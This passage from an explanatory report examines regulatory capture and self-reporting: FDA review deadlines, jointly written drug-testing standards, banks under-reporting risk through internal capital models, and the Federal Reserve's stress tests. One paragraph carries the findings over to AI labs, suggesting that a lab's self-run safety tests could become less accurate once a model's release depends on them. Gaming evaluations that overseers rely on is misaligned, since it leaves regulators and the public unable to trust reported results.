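The drugs that reach a deadline may be the ones that reviewers had doubts about from the start. In Carpenter's own model, greater uncertainty means a longer review. Drugs approved near the deadline could therefore have some extra safety problems even if nobody had rushed. The 2012 study tried to correct for this by matching similar drugs, but matching can't account for doubts that reviewers never recorded.

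Even if the deadlines did cause harm, capture would be hard to show, because patient groups had also wanted faster reviews and earlier access to a good drug can save lives. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), the proposed new terms would let the FDA extend a deadline once at its discretion, which may relieve some of the pressure.

### Standards that regulators and companies write together

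Drug companies also help write the technical standards for their own tests. In 1990 the drug regulators of the European Community, Japan and the United States, together with an industry association from each, founded the International Conference on Harmonisation, now called the International Council for Harmonisation. They wanted companies to run one set of tests for all three markets instead of repeating them. Experts from the agencies and the industry draft the guidelines together, and then the regulators adopt them.

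One of their first topics was how long to test drugs on animals. Some harm appears only after months of daily doses, so companies run long studies in a rodent, usually the rat, and a non-rodent, often the dog. American regulators had generally expected these studies to last 12 months, while European regulators accepted six. In the early 1990s the parties agreed on six months for rodents. In 1998 they agreed on nine months for non-rodents, although Europe continued to accept six.

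The sociologists John Abraham and Tim Reed criticised these changes in *Progress, Innovation and Regulatory Science in Drug Development* (2002), arguing that regulators and companies had used the language of scientific progress to justify looser safety standards. Shorter studies save companies time and money, but Abraham and Reed saw no good evidence that patients would get better drugs in return. A six-month study also can't detect harm that first appears in the eighth month.

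The regulators replied that the extra months rarely revealed anything that would change a decision. For drugs taken long-term, companies usually also run a cancer study in rats that lasts about two years, which gives them another chance to notice slow damage. For non-rodents, regulators reviewed cases in their own files. They didn't settle on six months because some toxic effects had appeared only after that, but they concluded that nine months would be enough for most drugs. A common standard also spares animals, because companies don't have to repeat a study for another country.

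The industry's experts helped draft rules that their companies then had to follow, which is clear influence over standards. This comes closer to capture than faster approval for familiar companies does, because the industry helped shorten the studies required in the US, and the public interest in detecting harm is definite enough to argue about. The dispute is over whether the shorter studies made patients less safe. The strongest evidence for Abraham and Reed's view would be a drug that injured patients in a way that a shorter study missed and a 12-month study would have revealed.

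## What happened when bank supervisors adopted the banks' own risk models?

Drug companies helped write the rules for testing their drugs, but the FDA still decided whether each drug had passed. Bank supervisors gave up more control in the 1990s, when they let large banks use their own statistical models of losses, called internal models, to calculate how much capital the rules required them to hold.

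A bank's capital is the funding that comes from its owners rather than from depositors and lenders. A bank with $100 billion of assets and $8 billion of capital can lose $8 billion and still repay everyone it owes. Owners often prefer to put in less, because the same profit on a smaller investment is a higher rate of return. Governments set a minimum because the public may have to pay when a bank fails. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors from the main financial centres, negotiates common minimums that its members then put into national rules.

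### How the banks' models got into the rules

In April 1993 the Committee proposed a standard formula for market risk, the risk that a bank loses money because the prices of shares, bonds, currencies or commodities move. The largest banks already measured this risk with their own models. They objected that the formula was cruder and gave them too little credit for diversification, even though a bank with many different investments rarely loses on all of them at once.

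In October 1994 J.P. Morgan published RiskMetrics, a version of its own risk model, and gave it away with the market data needed to run it. This let supervisors and smaller banks see how such a model worked, which made the banks' approach easier to judge.

The Basel Committee changed course in April 1995 and adopted a new rule in January 1996. Its *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) presents the change as a response to "the industry's request to allow banks to use proprietary in-house models". This is an unusually clear case of industry influence over standards, since a method that banks had developed for their own use became part of the rule they had to follow. RiskMetrics' contribution is less clear. The dates are consistent with it having had some influence, but other large banks had similar models and also wanted to use them.

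The models estimate value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely. If a bank's one-day value at risk is $10 million at the 99 per cent level, the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on one trading day in 100. The figure does not measure how much more, so the loss on that day could be $11 million or $500 million.

Under the 1996 rule, a bank calculated its value at risk every day at the 99 per cent level, assuming that it held the same investments for ten trading days. Its required capital was the previous day's figure or three times the average over the last 60 business days, whichever was higher. A bank with an average value at risk of $100 million therefore normally needed $300 million in capital.

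Banks complained that multiplying by three was excessive, and some argued that their models were precise enough to need no multiplier. The Basel Committee kept it, replying that extreme price movements are more common than many models assume, that markets can suddenly stop behaving as they did in the past, and that models usually leave out trading within the day.

Supervisors accepted the banks' method but set their own safety margin, so the rule was also much stricter than RiskMetrics, which estimated one-day losses at the 95 per cent level. If losses follow a bell curve, a RiskMetrics figure of $10 million corresponds to a ten-day, 99 per cent figure of about $45 million and required capital of about $134 million. RiskMetrics also gave 99 per cent of the weight in its daily estimates to the latest 74 trading days, whereas the Committee required at least a year of data.

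The banks did win some concessions. In the 1995 draft, a bank had to add up its value at risk for interest rates, shares, currencies and commodities, as if it could suffer its worst losses in all four at once. The final rule let it take account of diversification across the four if supervisors were satisfied with its system. Suppose a bank has a value at risk of $60 million for interest rates, $50 million for shares and $40 million for currencies. Under the draft, the total would be $150 million. If the three risks are unrelated, the combined figure is the square root of 60² + 50² + 40², or about $88 million. Required capital is three times the combined figure, so it falls from $450 million to about $263 million.

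The Committee was more cautious about losses specific to one company's shares or bonds, because banks had offered little evidence that their models captured these losses on bonds. A bank that modelled them still had to hold at least half the capital the standard formula required. The Committee later removed this minimum, according to the Open Risk Manual's *BCBS 24 A*. The Basel Committee's *Modifications to the Market Risk Amendment* explains that, instead, banks whose models missed the risk of a sudden event or default had to use a multiplier of four for this part of the calculation.

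Using the models generally reduced a bank's required capital, as supervisors intended. The Basel Committee (1996) reported estimates from major banks' actual portfolios showing that internal models would usually produce a lower requirement than the standard formula. The Committee welcomed this result because it gave banks a reason to develop good models. Banks that already had them could benefit first.

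### Why a bank might report too little risk

Supervisors backtested the models, comparing a bank's estimates with what happened afterwards. Each day the bank lost more than its one-day value at risk counted as an exception. An accurate model should produce two or three exceptions in a year of 250 trading days. If a bank had five or more, supervisors raised its multiplier.

| Exceptions in the past year | Multiplier | Capital if average value at risk is $100 million |
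|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 3.00 | $300 million |
| 5 | 3.40 | $340 million |
| 6 | 3.50 | $350 million |
| 7 | 3.65 | $365 million |
| 8 | 3.75 | $375 million |
| 9 | 3.85 | $385 million |
| 10 or more | 4.00 | $400 million |

This penalty was too small to remove the temptation to cheat. Suppose a bank's true value at risk is $100 million but it reports $75 million. Its required capital falls at once from $300 million to $225 million. If its losses follow a bell curve, it will have about ten exceptions over the next year, and its multiplier will rise to four. It then needs four times $75 million, or $300 million, the same as if it had reported honestly, but in the meantime it has held $75 million less capital.

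A bank that reported $90 million instead of $100 million would have a roughly even chance of avoiding a penalty. Supervisors could not simply make the penalty much harsher, because even a bank with an accurate model has about a one in nine chance of five or more exceptions through bad luck. They had other powers, including refusing to accept a model, but to use them they had to tell a dishonest bank from an unlucky one.

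Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, tested whether banks under-reported their risk. They collected 497 quarterly reports from some of the largest banks in the United States, Europe and Canada between 2002 and 2013. A bank that is short of capital has the most to gain from reporting less risk, because raising money is expensive when investors are worried about the bank. But if the bank estimates its risk honestly, it should still have exceptions on only 1 per cent of days, however weak or risky it is.

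Banks had more exceptions after their capital fell. A drop of one standard deviation, a typical-sized change in these data, was followed by 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter. The average number of exceptions was 0.54.

The financial crisis complicates this result. Banks averaged 1.52 exceptions a quarter in 2007–09, compared with 0.09 in 2002–06 and 0.15 in 2010–13. An accurate model should produce 0.63, so most banks seem to have overstated their risk in calm periods. A bank with a poor model could have lost capital in the crisis and then had more exceptions without intending to mislead. Begley and colleagues adjusted for conditions that affected all banks in the same quarter and for lasting differences between banks, but these adjustments don't rule out the possibility that a bank's model happened to fail around the time it lost capital.

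They therefore compared banks just below and just above the threshold of five exceptions. A bank with four has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, which brings closer supervision and a higher multiplier. A bank that has just crossed the threshold already faces many of these consequences. Model quality is unlikely to change sharply at that point, yet banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as those just below. This is better evidence that incentives affected the reports, though a bank may also have crossed the threshold because its model was worse.

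### Extending the models to loans

Trading is a small part of most banks' business compared with lending. The first Basel agreement, in 1988, sorted assets into a few broad groups, each with a risk weight, and required banks to hold capital equal to 8 per cent of their weighted assets. Most company loans had a weight of 100 per cent, so a €100 million loan required €8 million of capital whether the borrower was sound or close to failure. Since risky borrowers pay more interest, banks had a reason to prefer them.

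In 2004, the Committee published its second agreement, Basel II, which let banks with suitable systems estimate the risk of each loan themselves. Under the simpler version, a bank estimated the probability that a borrower would default within a year. Under the advanced version, it also estimated how much it would lose in a default, how much the borrower would owe by then, and how long the loan had left to run. The Committee's formula turned these estimates into a risk weight.

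For example, a company with a default probability of 0.38 per cent gets a risk weight of 65 per cent under the simpler version, so an unsecured loan of €100 million requires about €5.2 million of capital instead of €8 million. If the true probability is 0.54 per cent, the loan should require about €6.1 million. An error of 0.16 percentage points therefore leaves the bank with about 15 per cent less capital for this loan than the rule intended.

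Banks and supervisors tested the new method before it took effect. The Committee wanted total bank capital to stay about the same, with a modest reduction for banks that used the more advanced approaches. A trial by US agencies, published in 2005, found that minimum capital requirements would fall by 15.5 per cent in total across 26 institutions and by 26 per cent at the median one. The Committee's own trial, published in 2006, found a smaller fall of about 7 per cent for large international banks in the main economies. The US agencies delayed adoption by a year and planned limits on how fast capital could fall.

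### What German banks reported once it mattered

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) examines what happened after Germany introduced Basel II in 2007. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the data applied to use internal models for loans, but those 45 made about half of the loans. To qualify, a bank needed an expensive risk-management system and had to show that it had used its models internally for at least three years. The rule therefore favoured banks that had built their systems early, which in Germany were the largest banks.

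Supervisors approved the models one group of loans at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans under its own models and others still under the standard approach. The bank estimated default probabilities for both groups, but only the estimates for the first affected its required capital. Two banks could also lend to the same company when only one had moved its loan to its own model. Both were estimating the same company's chance of default, so their estimates should have been similar.

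Banks reported default probabilities that were 22 to 29 per cent lower for the same company in the same year when the estimate affected required capital than when it did not. The gap remained after Behn and colleagues accounted for differences between banks.

The low estimates were also wrong. In every year from 2008 to 2012, loans under the models defaulted more often than the banks had predicted. For loans where predictions did not yet affect required capital, the same banks' predictions were about right in the first year and slightly too pessimistic afterwards. The table divides the loans under the models into four equal groups by reported risk. For each group, it shows the capital required for €100 of unsecured lending and the capital that would have been required if banks had used actual default rates.

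| Reported chance of default | Capital required | Capital based on actual defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1–0.4% | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4–1.1% | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Over 1.1% | €13.50 | €14.30 |

The gap was largest for the loans that banks called safest. Banks reported an average default probability of 0.06 per cent for them, while the actual rate was 0.53 per cent. Understating risk saves the most capital on these loans because the Committee's formula is steepest at low probabilities. By a rough calculation, using actual default rates for all four groups would have raised required capital by €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent.

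The banks' risk estimates were too low in the recovery as well as the recession, and banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same borrower. Both findings make it less likely that the banks simply made honest mistakes during a difficult period for the economy. Banks also charged about 8.8 per cent interest on the loans under the models, compared with 7.9 per cent on the others, which suggests that they knew those loans were risky. The interest rate comparison covers only a small part of the sample, and Behn and colleagues had to work out the rates from other records.

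Selection is also an unlikely explanation. Banks had to start with models for which they had plenty of data, and supervisors held back the weaker ones, so the first models in use should have been the most accurate.

There is little sign that banks falsified existing records, since they didn't significantly reduce a borrower's estimated risk when its loan moved to the new system. The errors were larger for loans made after the reform than for those made just before it. One plausible reason is that staff stopped recording unfavourable impressions of a borrower, such as doubts about its managers, once those impressions could raise the bank's capital requirement. That would have made the model's inputs less accurate without any change to the model itself.

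The same banks could estimate risk fairly well when nothing depended on their estimates, so a firm's record from before a mandate may not be a reliable guide to its behavior afterward. If a law made a model's release depend on the AI lab's own test results, the accuracy of the lab's earlier voluntary tests would be poor evidence that the later results were accurate.

Supervisors struggled to notice the errors because many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters. Banks that adopted the models increased their lending by about 9 per cent relative to those that didn't, and the large banks gained at the expense of smaller ones. Some of the extra lending may have been useful lending that the old rules had discouraged, but Behn and colleagues don't weigh this benefit against the harm from weaker banks.

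### Different banks, the same loan

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, looked for a similar pattern in large loans that several banks make together. American supervisors collect each bank's risk estimates for these loans. The data covered 15 banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. For each loan, they compared a bank's estimate with the median estimate of the banks that shared it.

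Some banks were consistently more optimistic than others. One bank's reported default probabilities averaged 25 per cent below the median, while another's averaged 69 per cent above it. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. Across whole loan portfolios, the gap between banks with low and high capital was as large as one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by about a third.

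To test whether banks with little capital are simply run by people who worry less about risk, Plosser and Santos looked at changes within each bank. They found that a bank's risk estimates fell relative to its peers' when its capital was lower. The pattern was stronger for larger loans, where a low estimate saves more capital, and for loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less. Managers' general optimism wouldn't easily explain all of these results.

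The comparison measures disagreement between banks rather than errors in predicting defaults, so it doesn't show which bank was right. Some of the banks were also still preparing to use their models for their official capital figures. The published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), keeps the main finding. It also reports that estimates from banks with less capital explained the interest rates on loans less well, so those estimates seem to have been less informative as well as lower.

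The German data show that low risk estimates could be badly wrong. In the American data, banks disagreed about the risk of identical loans in ways that served their own interests. In the trading data, weak banks' losses exceeded their own estimates more often. Each set of data has gaps, but explaining all three results without incentives would require three separate coincidences.

### Did the banks capture the Committee?

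A bank that reports too little risk is getting around a rule, which is different from capturing the people who write it. The political scientists Ranjit Lall and Kevin Young, who both published on the question in 2012, disagree about whether large banks had also captured the Basel Committee.

Lall argued in *From Failure to Failure* that large international banks shaped Basel II to suit themselves. They had a well-organised lobby, the Institute of International Finance, and close contacts with members of the Basel Committee, and they got involved at the start, when the main choices were still open. Smaller banks and developing countries came later and found it hard to reopen decisions. The resulting agreement missed the Committee's own aims and cut capital requirements for the banks with the best access.

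Young, in *Transnational Regulatory Capture?*, agreed that the banks had exceptional access to the Committee but found that they often didn't get what they wanted. Their largest defeat was over full credit models, which estimate how likely borrowers are to default both individually and together. Banks wanted supervisors to accept these models, as they had accepted the banks' trading models. The Committee let banks supply estimates for each borrower but kept control of the formula that turned those estimates into required capital.

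The negotiations of 1995 and 1996 offer evidence for both sides. The Committee rejected the banks' complaints about the multiplier, the most important number in the rule. But it gave way on diversification and, later, on the minimum for modelled losses on individual shares and bonds.

Young and Lall disagree partly because Young tracks individual requests, many of which failed, while Lall looks at what the large banks ended up with. A lobby that gets only three of the ten things it asks for may still have done very well if those three are worth billions. Lobbyists also often ask for more than they expect to get, so counting refusals can make regulators look tougher than they were.

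Lall's case meets more of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture than most cases do. The Committee had stated its aims, so the result can be compared with them. The trial calculations predicted a shift away from one of those aims, and the banks' lobbying is well documented. It is hard to show that lobbying caused an appreciable part of the shift, because many supervisors sincerely believed that the old risk weights were crude and that modern models would do better. They were right about the weights, and they had no German default data to consult in 2004.

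The large banks clearly influenced the standard, and the case that they captured their supervisors is respectable but unproven. Even if the supervisors trusted the banks' expertise in good faith, the public may not have been much better protected, because the rule depended on information only the banks had and gave them a financial reason to distort it.

### Putting limits on the models

After the financial crisis of 2007–09, supervisors relied less on what banks told them. In the United States, they began running their own stress tests. The Basel Committee kept internal models but agreed in December 2017 to restrict them more tightly as part of the Basel III reforms. Banks could no longer use their own models for operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, lawsuits and failed systems, or use the advanced approach for loans to large companies.

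The broadest new limit was the output floor. A bank's required capital depends on its risk-weighted assets. Under the floor, a bank that calculates these with its own models must use a figure that is at least 72.5 per cent of what the standard approach would give. If the standard approach gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. At 8 per cent, its required capital is then €5.8 billion instead of €4.8 billion.

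Once a bank reaches the floor, it gains nothing by reporting less risk. But using its own models can still cut its capital requirement by up to 27.5 per cent, and a bank above the floor can gain by understating risk. The floor applies to the bank's total, so cautious estimates for some loans can offset unusually low estimates for others. The Committee also set a minimum default probability of 0.05 per cent for company loans. That would have made little difference to the German loans that banks rated safest, whose reported default probability averaged 0.06 per cent.

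American law already had a tougher limit. Since 2011 the largest banks have had to calculate their capital ratios with both their own models and the standard approach, and regulators have used the lower ratio. A bank's models could therefore raise its capital requirement but not reduce it below the standard one.

In 2023 US agencies proposed rules to implement the rest of Basel III, and they expected the rules to raise capital requirements by 16 per cent for affected bank groups. A softer version in 2024 would have raised them by 9 per cent for the largest banks, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). The 2023 proposal failed because Congress, the banking industry and some Federal Reserve governors opposed it, according to Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026).

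The agencies tried again in March 2026. Their proposal would stop banks with at least $700 billion in assets from using internal models to set capital for loans, according to Orrick (2026). These banks could still use models for market risk if supervisors approved them, with a standard approach as a fallback (Jones Day, *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework*, 2026). The proposal would also replace value at risk with expected shortfall, which averages the losses on the worst days and so takes some account of their size.

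For loans, the banks' own judgement would still matter only in deciding which companies were "investment grade", meaning unlikely to default. If a bank's internal rating system put a company in that class, the risk weight on its loan would be 65 per cent instead of the current standard of 100 per cent (Sullivan & Cromwell's *Bank Regulatory Capital* (2026)). At a capital requirement of 8 per cent, this would reduce the capital required for a $100 million loan from $8 million to $5.2 million. The rating system would have to meet set criteria, but the bank would still be tempted to raise the rating of a borrower just below the line.

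Regulators can limit the models without requiring more capital. The agencies estimated that the new rules, together with changes to the stress tests and to an extra requirement for the very largest banks, would reduce capital requirements for the biggest banks by about 4.8 per cent. The Federal Reserve's board approved the proposals by six votes to one. Supporters argued that the existing rules counted some risks twice. The change from a planned increase to a planned cut suits the large banks, but it isn't enough to show regulatory capture, since the old requirements may have been too high.

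The rules were still not final at the start of December 2026. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected the board to vote on them by the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*).

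## What changed when bank supervisors ran the test themselves?

By early 2009 few investors trusted what large American banks said about their losses. The government had put public money into most of these banks, and outsiders couldn't tell which would need more. Supervisors responded with a stress test, an estimate of whether a bank would keep enough capital through a severe recession. They set the recession scenario, challenged the banks' figures and published a result for each bank by name.

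### The test of 2009

The Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies tested the 19 largest bank holding companies, which held two-thirds of the assets in the US banking system. More than 150 examiners, economists, accountants and other specialists worked on the test, according to Bernanke's (2009) *Statement regarding the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*. The agencies started in late February and published the results on 7 May.

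Every bank had to use the same two scenarios. One followed the forecasts of the time. In the harsher one, unemployment averaged 10.3 per cent in 2010 and house prices fell by 22 per cent in 2009 and another 7 per cent in 2010. Each bank estimated its losses and income for those two years. Supervisors had given the banks a range of likely loss rates for each type of loan, according to the Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009). The harsher range for credit cards was 18 to 20 per cent over two years, so a bank with $50 billion in card loans would normally have to assume losses of $9 billion to $10 billion. It could argue for a lower figure if it had evidence. Supervisors compared the 19 submissions with each other and with their own benchmarks, and changed estimates they didn't believe.

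The supervisors then worked out how much capital each bank would have left. For most banks, the stricter requirement was to have common equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first, of at least 4 per cent of risk-weighted assets at the end of 2010. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of these assets and $6 billion of common equity. If it loses $8 billion and earns $4 billion, it will have $2 billion left, which is $2 billion short of the $4 billion it needs.

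According to the Federal Reserve's results report, ten of the 19 banks had too little common equity, though nearly all had enough capital on a broader measure. The harsher scenario implied losses of about $599 billion across all 19. Based on their position at the end of 2008, the ten needed $185 billion more. First-quarter results and deals already under way, mainly Citigroup's plan to convert preferred shares into common ones, covered $110 billion. That left $75 billion, almost half of it at Bank of America.

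The banks had until 8 June to submit a plan and until 9 November to carry it out. The Treasury promised to provide the money if private investors wouldn't. Without this promise, announcing that a bank was short of capital might have frightened its lenders into withdrawing their money. By the November deadline, nine of the ten had met their targets. The tenth, the car-loan company GMAC, later got more money from the Treasury.

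Investors had reason to believe the results. The harsher scenario assumed banks would lose 9.1 per cent of their loans over two years, more than in the worst years of the 1930s. Supervisors published enough detail for analysts to check the estimates against their own. *The Information Value of the Stress Test* (Morgan, Peristiani and Savino, 2014) found that investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks would fall short, but that the size of the gaps was new information to them.

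An official European test in July 2010 was much less convincing, and publishing its results did little good because the test was too easy. It found only seven of 91 banks short of capital, by a total of €3.5 billion. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but within months the Irish government needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks.

The American supervisors weren't fully independent of the banks either. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2009 that several banks had persuaded the supervisors to reduce the shortfalls in the preliminary findings. Some of the reductions may have corrected real mistakes, but outsiders couldn't check.

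### The Federal Reserve builds its own models

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made the emergency exercise mandatory. Cook (2026), in *Statement on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, says the annual tests began in 2011 and credits them with letting supervisors raise weaknesses with banks early. Cook is a Federal Reserve governor, so this is partly the Fed's view of its own work.

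In 2009, the banks made the first estimates themselves. For the annual tests, the Federal Reserve collected detailed data on their loans and investments and ran its own models. Two banks with identical loans would therefore get identical projected losses, and a bank could not improve its result in the Federal Reserve's calculation by understating its risk, as it could with internal models.

The Federal Reserve still depended on banks for the data, and its models could be wrong. But an error in a model would apply to every bank with similar loans, and supervisors could correct it without first proving that anyone had been dishonest.

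Banks also had to run their own stress tests and submit a capital plan setting out their proposed dividends and share buybacks. The Federal Reserve could object to a plan on quantitative grounds if the bank would have too little capital in the test. Its qualitative review was closer to an audit than to a product test, because it could also object if supervisors didn't trust the way the bank planned, even if the bank had enough capital.

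### How Citigroup failed with enough capital

In March 2014 the Federal Reserve objected to five of 30 capital plans. Only one bank, Zions, had too little capital. The other four, including Citigroup, failed on the quality of their planning.

Citigroup's main capital ratio would have stayed above 6 per cent in the test, where the minimum was 5 per cent. The bank wanted to raise its quarterly dividend from one cent a share to five and buy back $6.4 billion of shares. The Federal Reserve found that Citigroup couldn't adequately project revenue and losses for important parts of its international business. The scenarios the bank designed for its internal tests also didn't reflect everything it did. Supervisors had already told the bank about some of these problems, and it hadn't fixed them well enough.

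None of the problems alone would have led to an objection, but together they made supervisors doubt the whole plan. Citigroup had to keep its dividend at one cent and its buybacks at the existing level of $1.2 billion. A year later it passed, and the Federal Reserve allowed both the five-cent dividend and a larger buyback.

This penalty fits Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid well. It hurt shareholders and embarrassed executives but didn't threaten to close the bank, so the Federal Reserve could realistically use it. It also gave Citigroup's risk staff a strong argument for a bigger budget.

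Banks complained that the standard was vague. A bank can calculate whether it has 5 per cent capital, but not whether an examiner will find its planning good enough. Supervisors could use their discretion to catch a superficial plan, but they could also use it inconsistently, and a bank that failed had little chance of a meaningful appeal.

### Did banks with strong risk systems fare better?

Good planning improved a bank's chance of passing a review of its planning, almost by definition, but it is much harder to say whether building the systems before the law required them helped. JPMorgan, which published a version of its risk model in 1994, had as strong a claim as any bank to be an early builder. In 2013 the Federal Reserve found weaknesses in its capital planning and made it submit a new plan. The bank had recently lost more than $6 billion on trades that its controls failed to stop,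 so its early reputation was a poor guide to its later practice.

*Bank Stress Testing: Public Interest or Regulatory Capture?* (Schneider, Strahan and Yang, 2023) found that banks with political or regulatory connections did not get easier tests. The large trading banks, whose failure would do the most damage, faced the toughest tests. They submitted more cautious capital plans than other banks but still failed more often. These results count against the view that the most powerful banks had captured the test, at least in the years the study covers. The study doesn't isolate the effect of building oversight early, because the banks with the most elaborate risk systems were also the largest and most complicated.

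The clearest supervisory relief came later and depended on banks' performance. In 2017 the Federal Reserve stopped using the qualitative objection for smaller and simpler banks. In 2019 it exempted most of the rest, saying that the largest firms had improved their planning. To qualify for the 2019 exemption, a bank generally had to have taken part for four years and passed in the fourth. Supervisors could still criticise a bank's planning in ordinary examinations, but they had given up a public penalty that made Citigroup act.

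### How banks adapted to the test

Glasserman and Tangirala (2015), in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, found that banks' projected losses in 2013 and 2014 were almost perfectly correlated, so a bank with high projected losses one year nearly always had them the next. This suggests that banks could work out much of what the Federal Reserve's models would do without seeing them. It doesn't prove that the test was bad, because banks' loans change slowly and a risky bank usually stays risky for more than a year.

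Investors still learned from the test results. *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner, 2017) found that share prices moved more and trading increased when results came out, especially for riskier and more indebted banks.

There is also evidence that banks tried to look safer for the test. *An Examination of Bank Behavior Around Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (Cornett, Minnick and colleagues, 2020) found that tested banks raised their capital ratios more than other banks did in the quarter on which the test was based, but the increase disappeared in later quarters. If the banks had been trying to become safer, it would probably have lasted longer.

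Changes in lending are harder to interpret. *Lending Implications of U.S. Bank Stress Tests* (Acharya, Berger and Roman, 2018) found that tested banks lent less, particularly to risky borrowers. *Stress Tests and Small Business Lending* (Cortés, Demyanyk and colleagues, 2020) found that the most affected banks moved small-business lending away from riskier areas. Total credit did not fall, apparently because smaller banks filled the gap. A bank that avoids loans the test treats harshly may be gaming the test or doing what supervisors wanted, depending on whether the test assesses those loans correctly.

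### From a test score to a lawsuit

In 2020 the Federal Reserve linked the test directly to each bank's capital requirement by creating the stress capital buffer. The buffer equals the fall in a bank's capital ratio during the test plus a year of planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5 per cent. If a bank's ratio falls from 12 to 8.5 per cent and its planned dividends are worth 0.5 per cent, its buffer is 4 per cent. The bank must hold this on top of the basic 4.5 per cent minimum and any other requirements.

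The buffer made the consequences of a bad result more predictable than they had been when a supervisor could object. But each bank now faced a binding requirement set by a model it couldn't fully see and a scenario it couldn't comment on. That strengthened the banks' argument that the models and scenarios were really rules, which American agencies usually have to publish for comment before adopting.

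Banks had wanted the Federal Reserve to disclose more about its models for years. It began doing so in 2019, while trying to keep its ability to test banks independently (Federal Reserve 2019). The congressional watchdog GAO (2024) interviewed 12 banks and found that they generally liked the changes since 2017, though some still wanted more information.

On 23 December 2024, the Federal Reserve announced it would seek comment on all of its loss and revenue models and on each year's scenarios. The Federal Reserve's *Due to evolving legal landscape & changes in the framework* (2024) attributes the decision to changes in administrative law. Six months earlier, the Supreme Court had told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. Banking and business groups sued the next day anyway. SIFMA's *Fed Proposal Marks Progress in Improving Stress Test Transparency* lists the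 plaintiffs as the Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association, the US Chamber of Commerce and two Ohio business groups.

The evidence that legal pressure changed the policy is unusually clear. Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, supported the changes and said openly that the Federal Reserve had made its 2024 commitment in order to avoid litigation, acting "only after a lawsuit became inevitable" (*Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, 2025). No court had ruled on whether the secrecy was illegal. The two sides asked the court to pause the case while the Federal Reserve worked on new rules (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2025).

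In October 2025 the Federal Reserve published its models and proposed scenarios. In February 2026 it froze the banks' existing buffers until 2027 so that it could calculate new ones with models that reflected public comments. Governor Michael Barr dissented, objecting that the freeze left buffers "at outdated levels" (Barr 2026). The freeze may not have helped banks overall, since new buffers might have been lower for some of them. The 2026 test projected $708 billion of losses at 32 banks, but a fall of only 1.6 percentage points in their combined capital ratio, less than in other recent years (Federal Reserve 2026).

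The board adopted the final rules in late September 2026 by six votes to one, with Barr against. The public can now comment every year on the scenarios and on important changes to the models. From 2028, each bank's buffer will reflect its average result over two years, according to 鲍 in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. If a bank's yearly results implied buffers of 3, 5 and 3 per cent, its requirement would be 4 per cent in both the second and third years, instead of 5 and then 3. The Federal Reserve expects the changes to roughly halve the yearly volatility of capital requirements without materially changing their overall level.

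| Period | Who estimated the losses | What a bad result led to | What banks could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Banks, with corrections by supervisors | An order to raise capital, with the Treasury as a backstop | Scenarios and typical loss rates |
| 2012–19 | The Federal Reserve, alongside the banks' own tests | A possible block on higher dividends and buybacks | Scenarios and general descriptions of the models |
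| 2020–25 | The Federal Reserve | A higher capital requirement | More detail on the models, but not the full models until October 2025 |
| Under the 2026 rules | The Federal Reserve | A higher requirement, averaged over two years from 2028 | Full models and draft scenarios, both open to comment |

### Should banks see the test in advance?

The case for disclosure is partly about fairness. A bank that must hold billions of dollars more because of a model should be able to check it and object to errors. Bowman pointed out that the test had never had a meaningful appeals process and that its results varied too much from year to year. Secrecy could also leave bad models uncorrected. A bank that lends to farmers may know more about farm loans than a modeller in Washington, and outside economists can look for mistakes that make the test too easy as well as too hard.

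Barr made the fullest case against full disclosure in a September 2025 speech, *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, comparing it to handing out an exam beforehand. A published model might predict that a certain type of loan will lose 3 per cent in a recession, while a bank's own records suggest 6 per cent. If the bank makes $10 billion of these loans, the test would miss $300 million of likely losses. Other banks can read the same model and also choose the assets whose risk it underestimates, so the mistake spreads through the banking system.

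The Federal Reserve published its draft scenarios for the 2026 test in October 2025, but used the banks' positions at the end of December. According to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*, Cook voted for the final scenarios but acknowledged that advance notice could lead banks to adjust their balance sheets.

Barr (2025), in his dissent from the October proposals, also predicted that comments would make the test more lenient. Banks have reason to complain when a model overstates their losses, but not when it understates them. If the Federal Reserve accepts only valid complaints, each change may be an improvement, but the test will still become more lenient over time. The public could correct this by pointing out where the model understates losses, but few people outside banks have the data, skill and money to do so every year.

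Early signs suggest that comments matter, but they are too few to prove him right. The final 2026 scenarios assumed smaller price shocks for some securities and commodities than the draft did, according to a Federal Reserve staff memo, but were otherwise much the same. Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* that two provisions of the final framework also came from public comments.

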